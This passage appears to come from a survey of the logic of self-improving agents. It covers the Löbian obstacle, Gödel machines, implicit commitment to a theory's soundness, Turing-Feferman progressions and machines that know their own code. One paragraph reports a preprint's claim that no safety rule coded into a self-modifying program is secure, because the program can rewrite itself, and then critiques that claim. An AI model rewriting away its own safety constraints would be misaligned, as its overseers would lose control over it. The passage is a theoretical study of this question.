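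A proof can cover infinitely many cases, including ones that an opponent picks or that nobody has thought of, but it cannot correct a badly chosen goal. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between proving an improvement in a specified utility and proving that an agent can solve tasks beyond its resources.

The DGM never tries to prove that a successor's reasoning is sound, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle but also lacks the assurance that such a proof would give.

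### A claimed equivalence with the Gödel machine

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a preprint from July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a kind of introspective self-improvement as a goal for language models and claim that it is equivalent to the Gödel machine. They start from Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure f that turns every program into another program, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). One can therefore write a program that uses its own source code. Their program simulates its own code for up to a fixed number of steps, evaluates the record of the simulation and produces a modified version of itself.

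To get the equivalence, they replace the evaluator with one that accepts a rewrite only if the record contains a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem in an axiom system A. They replace the modifier with Schmidhuber's proof searcher. They prove that every program of this kind makes the same rewrites as some Gödel machine, and vice versa.

The two kinds of program accept rewrites under the same condition by definition, which makes this result less surprising. The theorem does not mention language models or cover programs that judge rewrites by benchmarks, such as the DGM. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also say they found no evidence that current language models have the complete access to their own workings that the construction requires.

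The construction also has a gap. The program begins by simulating itself for T steps, so the simulated copy does the same. Recording T steps takes more than T steps, so the copy cannot finish this stage within the T recorded steps, and the record contains no finished proof for the evaluator to find. The equivalence proof seems to assume that the program simulates only its problem solver and proof searcher, which would avoid the problem.

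A second theorem shows that these programs are also globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, assuming that A is consistent and can express the utility. As with Schmidhuber's theorem, A must also be sound about target theorems, and in general A cannot prove that it is.

A program that makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, for the same reasons, therefore has the same difficulty in approving a successor that relies on proofs in A. In response to this Löbian obstacle, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang ask only for approximate trust in a successor over T steps. They concede that such a program gives up global optimality. The version with limited simulation therefore avoids the obstacle but has no optimality theorem, since the theorem applies only to the proof-based version.

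They also conclude that no safety rule written into such a program's code can be secure, because the program can eventually turn itself into any other program. Their proof replaces the program's own evaluator and modifier with ones that accept everything and try every possibility. A program that keeps its own modifier may be unable to become every other program. If the modifier always returns the code unchanged, the program never changes, and if it edits only one part of the code, a safety rule in another part stays as it is.

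## Whether trust in an unprovably sound system can be justified

A consistent T cannot prove its own soundness, but most mathematicians believe that PA is sound. Philosophers disagree about what justifies this belief and whether accepting PA commits someone to it.

### The implicit commitment thesis

One answer, which Walter Dean calls the implicit commitment thesis, is that anyone who accepts the axioms of T is thereby committed to further statements in T's language that do not follow from those axioms. The usual candidates are Con(T) and the reflection principles. The thesis has some immediate appeal because it would be odd to rely on T while suspecting that it proves 0 = 1.

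The most familiar argument for it goes as follows:

1. A person who accepts T believes its axioms, and therefore believes that they are true.
2. The rules of inference preserve truth, so by induction on the number of lines, everything T proves is true.
3. Believing that φ is true amounts to believing φ. So the person should believe, for every φ, that if T proves φ, then φ.

*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) accepts the conclusion but finds two weaknesses in the argument. On some popular theories of truth, the induction in line 2 fails. On the other popular theories, the person can simply prove that T is sound, but the proof uses the theory of truth as well as T. The commitment then comes from accepting both, so it was not implicit in accepting T.

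Brauer's own argument uses certainty instead of truth. A statement is mathematically certain for someone who has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. The argument has two premises:

- It is certain that if the axioms of T hold and T proves φ, then φ.
- If a conditional and its first half are both certain, so is its second half.

It follows that someone who is certain of T's axioms can also be certain that if T proves φ, then φ. They must know T through a description of its axioms, and □ must use the same description. Otherwise they might not recognise that □φ is about the system they accept. Brauer gives Robinson arithmetic as an example of a theory beyond mathematical doubt.

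The first premise is hard to doubt, but accepting it already requires more than T. Suppose T has finitely many axioms. T proves all of them, so if it also proved the first premise, it would prove □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only when it already proves φ. PA has infinitely many axioms, and no single arithmetical sentence is equivalent to all of them, so it is not clear how to state the premise for PA without the notion of truth that Brauer wanted to avoid.

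*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* derives uniform reflection from two principles about commitments. In simplified form, they are:

- If a fast program provably converts every proof in one system into a proof in another, then accepting the second system brings all the commitments of the first.
- If a weak theory of arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a system, then accepting that system brings a commitment to "for every n, φ(n)".

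T proves "if t is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)" for each particular string t and number n. Adding all these sentences to T as axioms yields no new theorems, so by the first principle the enlarged system has no commitments that T lacks. By the second principle, the enlarged system's commitments include uniform reflection for T, the general statement that, for every t and n, if t is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n).

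The second principle permits the inference that T cannot make, from each case to all cases. It also applies when T is unsound. For example, someone who accepted PA plus "not Con(PA)" would be committed to the consistency of that system, which the system refutes. A defender can reply that this is a good reason not to accept such a system, but a critic can reject the second principle without giving up any axiom of T.

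### Accepting T and stopping there

Dean argues that some people can coherently accept T and nothing beyond it. He calls a system epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept statements it cannot prove. Colclough (2024), in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, discusses an example from Daniel Isaacson. On this view, the theorems of PA are exactly the truths that a person can recognize from the concept of a natural number alone. Recognizing that Con(PA) is true requires other concepts. Someone who holds this view may well believe Con(PA), but has to justify it separately. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view undermines the fully general thesis, and defends a slightly weaker one.

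As a compromise, Nicolai and Piazza argue in *The implicit commitment for arithmetical theories* that accepting T always brings a small "semantic core" of commitments, such as the claim that T's axioms are true, while any further commitments depend on why the person accepts T. Graham Leigh proved that adding the core to a system with a modest amount of arithmetic yields no new theorems in the system's original language. A person can therefore accept the core of PA without being committed to any arithmetical claim that PA cannot prove. But for the same reason, the core does not yield Con(PA), so it would not help an agent that needs to trust future proofs.

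Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) argue in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* that the reason for accepting a theory such as T also affects the strength of the commitments that follow. People who use a theory only as an instrument take on weaker commitments, they argue, than people who accept it as a foundation.

In *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Halbach (2026) suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". He thinks that people who accept a theory T quickly also accept a theory of truth for it, or assume that some structure satisfies its axioms. They then construct an informal proof that T is sound and forget the additional assumptions they used.

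Halbach also presents what he calls the overthinking objection. It starts with PA plus a truth predicate that applies even to sentences about truth. The added axioms say that "not A" is true if and only if A is not, and that "A and B" is true if and only if both are, with a similar axiom for "for every n". This theory proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not. We can then add the axiom that all its theorems are true, add the same axiom for the enlarged theory, and so on. No finite number of rounds produces a false arithmetical theorem. But if we combine all the finite rounds and add the axiom once more, we get a contradiction. If commitments carried over without limit, anyone who accepted the first theory would be committed to every sentence.

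Halbach grants that a defender could call the first theory unreasonable, but the defender would then have to explain what makes a theory unreasonable. The objection does not threaten trust in PA itself. If PA is sound, then so are PA plus its arithmetical reflection principle and every later system built the same way.

### Whether the argument provides a new reason

Even if the thesis is correct, it justifies belief in T's soundness only for someone who already justifiably believes T's axioms. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, asks whether it gives even that person a new reason to think that T is consistent, and finds that the answer depends on a dispute from the philosophy of perception. Conservatives hold that a belief is justified only if the person already has justification for certain background assumptions. If T's consistency is one of them, the person must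 already have justification for it, so the argument provides no new reason. Liberals do not require this prior justification, so on their view the argument can provide one.

Another answer is that people may trust T without arguing for its soundness. Leon Horsten defends a view of this kind in *On reflection*, which quotes Tyler Burge's opinion that we know arithmetic to be consistent but that no proof adds much to our grounds for believing it. On this view, mathematical inquiry presupposes the consistency of the theory in use, and those engaged in it may rely on this presupposition by default. Brauer objects that such an entitlement is weaker than a justification, although it covers more theories. Entitlement seems closer to how people come to trust PA, since few of them have worked through a soundness proof.

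### The progressions of Turing and Feferman

A person who trusts PA can add its reflection principle as new axioms, and then has the same reason to trust the larger system. In 1939, Alan Turing studied the result of repeating this step. Stage 0 is PA, and each stage after it adds local reflection for the previous one. Stage ω combines the axioms of all the finite stages. Stage ω + 1 adds reflection for stage ω, and the process continues through further infinite numbers of this kind, called ordinals.

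To state reflection for stage ω, we need a formula that describes its axioms, and many formulas describe the same axioms. Turing proved that for every true statement that all numbers have some checkable property, there is a way of describing the stages so that stage ω + 1 proves the statement.

Goldbach's conjecture shows how this works. We describe stage ω by a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards. For each one that is the sum of two primes, the program adds the axioms of the next finite stage. If it ever finds one that is not such a sum, it adds the axioms of stage ω + 1 instead.

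1. If the conjecture is true, the program never finds an exception, and it lists exactly the usual axioms of stage ω.
2. If the conjecture is false, stage ω contains the axioms of stage ω + 1, which include reflection for stage ω. It then proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.
3. PA can carry out the reasoning in line 2, so PA proves "if stage ω is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true".
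4. Stage ω + 1 proves that stage ω is consistent, so it proves the conjecture.

This does not help anyone find out whether the conjecture is true. As Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) explain in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, we must already know that the statement is true to know that such a description gives the natural system. If the conjecture were false, the same description would give an inconsistent system, and trust in PA would be no reason to trust that system.

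Turing conjectured that his progressions could prove every true sentence of arithmetic. In 1962, Solomon Feferman refuted this for local reflection but proved it for uniform reflection. Pakhomov and colleagues show that a suitable ordering of length only ω + 1 is enough for any true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, …", where the rest is checkable. Some single paths through the ordinals even lead to every arithmetical truth. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic, and that Feferman stressed how little these results tell us about knowledge.

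Someone who uses only natural descriptions gains less, but even stage 1 proves Con(PA). To be safe, one can require that an earlier stage prove the next ordinal has no infinite descending sequence below it. According to Halbach, this allows at least every level below ε₀, the ordinal Gentzen used in his consistency proof for PA. But no consistent stage proves its own soundness.

### Machines that know their own code

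William Reinhardt, Timothy Carlson and Samuel Alexander studied a more general kind of reasoner than a formal system. Their machine is a program that lists sentences, and it "knows" φ, written Kφ, if φ is on its list. Every sentence on the list is true, and the list contains the axioms of PA and everything that follows logically from its entries. The sentences can contain K, so the machine may or may not know that it is truthful, which means knowing "if Kφ, then φ" for every φ.

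Reinhardt showed that such a machine cannot know both that it is truthful and exactly which program it is. Suppose it knows that it is program e, and let G be a sentence equivalent to "e never lists G".

1. The machine knows "G if and only if e never lists G", because PA proves this.
2. Since it knows its own code, it also knows "G if and only if not KG".
3. Since it knows that it is truthful, it knows "if KG, then G".
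4. From lines 2 and 3 it follows that KG leads to a contradiction, so the machine knows "not KG".
5. By line 2, it therefore knows G.
6. But everything it knows is true, so by line 4 it does not know G.

A truthful machine can know its own code or its own truthfulness without knowing the other. Carlson proved that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, as long as it does not know which program. Alexander constructed a truthful machine that knows its exact code but not that it is truthful, in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) and again in *A machine that knows its own code* (2013).

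Alexander's construction starts with a list of axioms for each number n. The nth list contains PA, the basic laws of knowledge and the statement that the machine knows exactly the sentences that program n outputs. It leaves out the statement that the machine knows it is truthful. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n outputs exactly the consequences of the nth list. The axioms about the machine's code are then true of program n, and from this Alexander proves that everything the machine knows is true.

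Löb's theorem concerns the provability formula □. T's own axioms and rules define □, so it always comes with an exact description of T. That is why a system with its own soundness as an axiom is inconsistent. K has no such definition, so these results allow a machine to hold consistently that everything it knows is true, provided it cannot work out which program K describes. A Gödel machine cannot meet this condition, because its axioms include its own initial software.

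Reinhardt's argument also does not depend on where the machine's knowledge comes from. The contradiction would still follow if sentences got onto the list through experiments or the word of a designer. Brauer similarly concludes that no person can be mathematically certain that a system whose axioms a program can recognise yields all and only the mathematically certain statements. Anyone who was certain of this about a system could, by the implicit commitment thesis, also be certain of its consistency, which the system does not prove.

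Alexander also considers infinite families of machines that know about each other. If the machines have a ranking with no infinite descent, each can know the exact code of all the machines and the truthfulness of those ranked below it. If the ranking descends forever, no such family exists in which the machines also know some basic facts about ordinals. The descending systems T₇, T₆ and so on run out for a similar reason. Fallenstein's endless sequence avoids this only by limiting the trust.

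### Whether people escape the limit

In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. He claimed that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a sentence that the machine cannot produce as true but that we can see is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended similar claims.

The standard reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that we can see only that if T is consistent, then G is true, and T can prove this too. To know more than T, we would have to know that T is consistent, and for an arbitrary system we often cannot tell. Even experts get this wrong. In 1932, the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems would not apply to Church's own system, which Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved inconsistent.

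Gödel concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first, but acknowledged that his theorems do not establish it. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that a person might be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one, the same position Carlson's machine is in.

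### Changing what the agent may act on

People have reason to trust PA if they understand its axioms and know that mathematicians have used them for decades without finding a contradiction. These reasons are not proofs in PA, so an agent that acts only on proofs in PA cannot use them, even if its memory contains all of them.

This is largely a fault of the rule for what the agent may act on. Designers who trust T can let the agent act on proofs in T plus uniform reflection for T. The agent can then infer "the bridge will hold" from "T has a proof that the bridge will hold", and the same change resolves all four of Weaver's cases when the proofs are in T. The larger system is sound if T is, but it may be inconsistent if T is consistent but not sound.

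The new rule still does not let the agent trust later proofs that use the new axioms. By Reinhardt's argument, replacing formal proof with some other source of certain knowledge would not help either, if the agent knows its own code and draws every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent that accepts high probability instead of certainty avoids the argument, but it gives up the kind of guarantee that proofs were meant to provide.

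People also have less of an advantage over such agents than it first appears. Someone who trusts PA is trusting a system much narrower than their own reasoning, and an agent that works in the larger system can trust T in the same way. Few people are certain in advance that everything they will ever conclude is true.

For an agent that acts in the world, T also contains claims about the agent's hardware and surroundings, and the case for implicit commitment to such a theory is weaker. Brauer's argument covers only theories that are mathematically certain, and Brauer doubts that it extends to theories with much weaker support. Suppose the designers of a Gödel machine are 99% sure of each of 200 independent axioms about its processor and sensors. They can reasonably believe each axiom, but the chance that all 200 are true is only 13%, so they should not believe in advance whatever the machine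 proves from all of them together.
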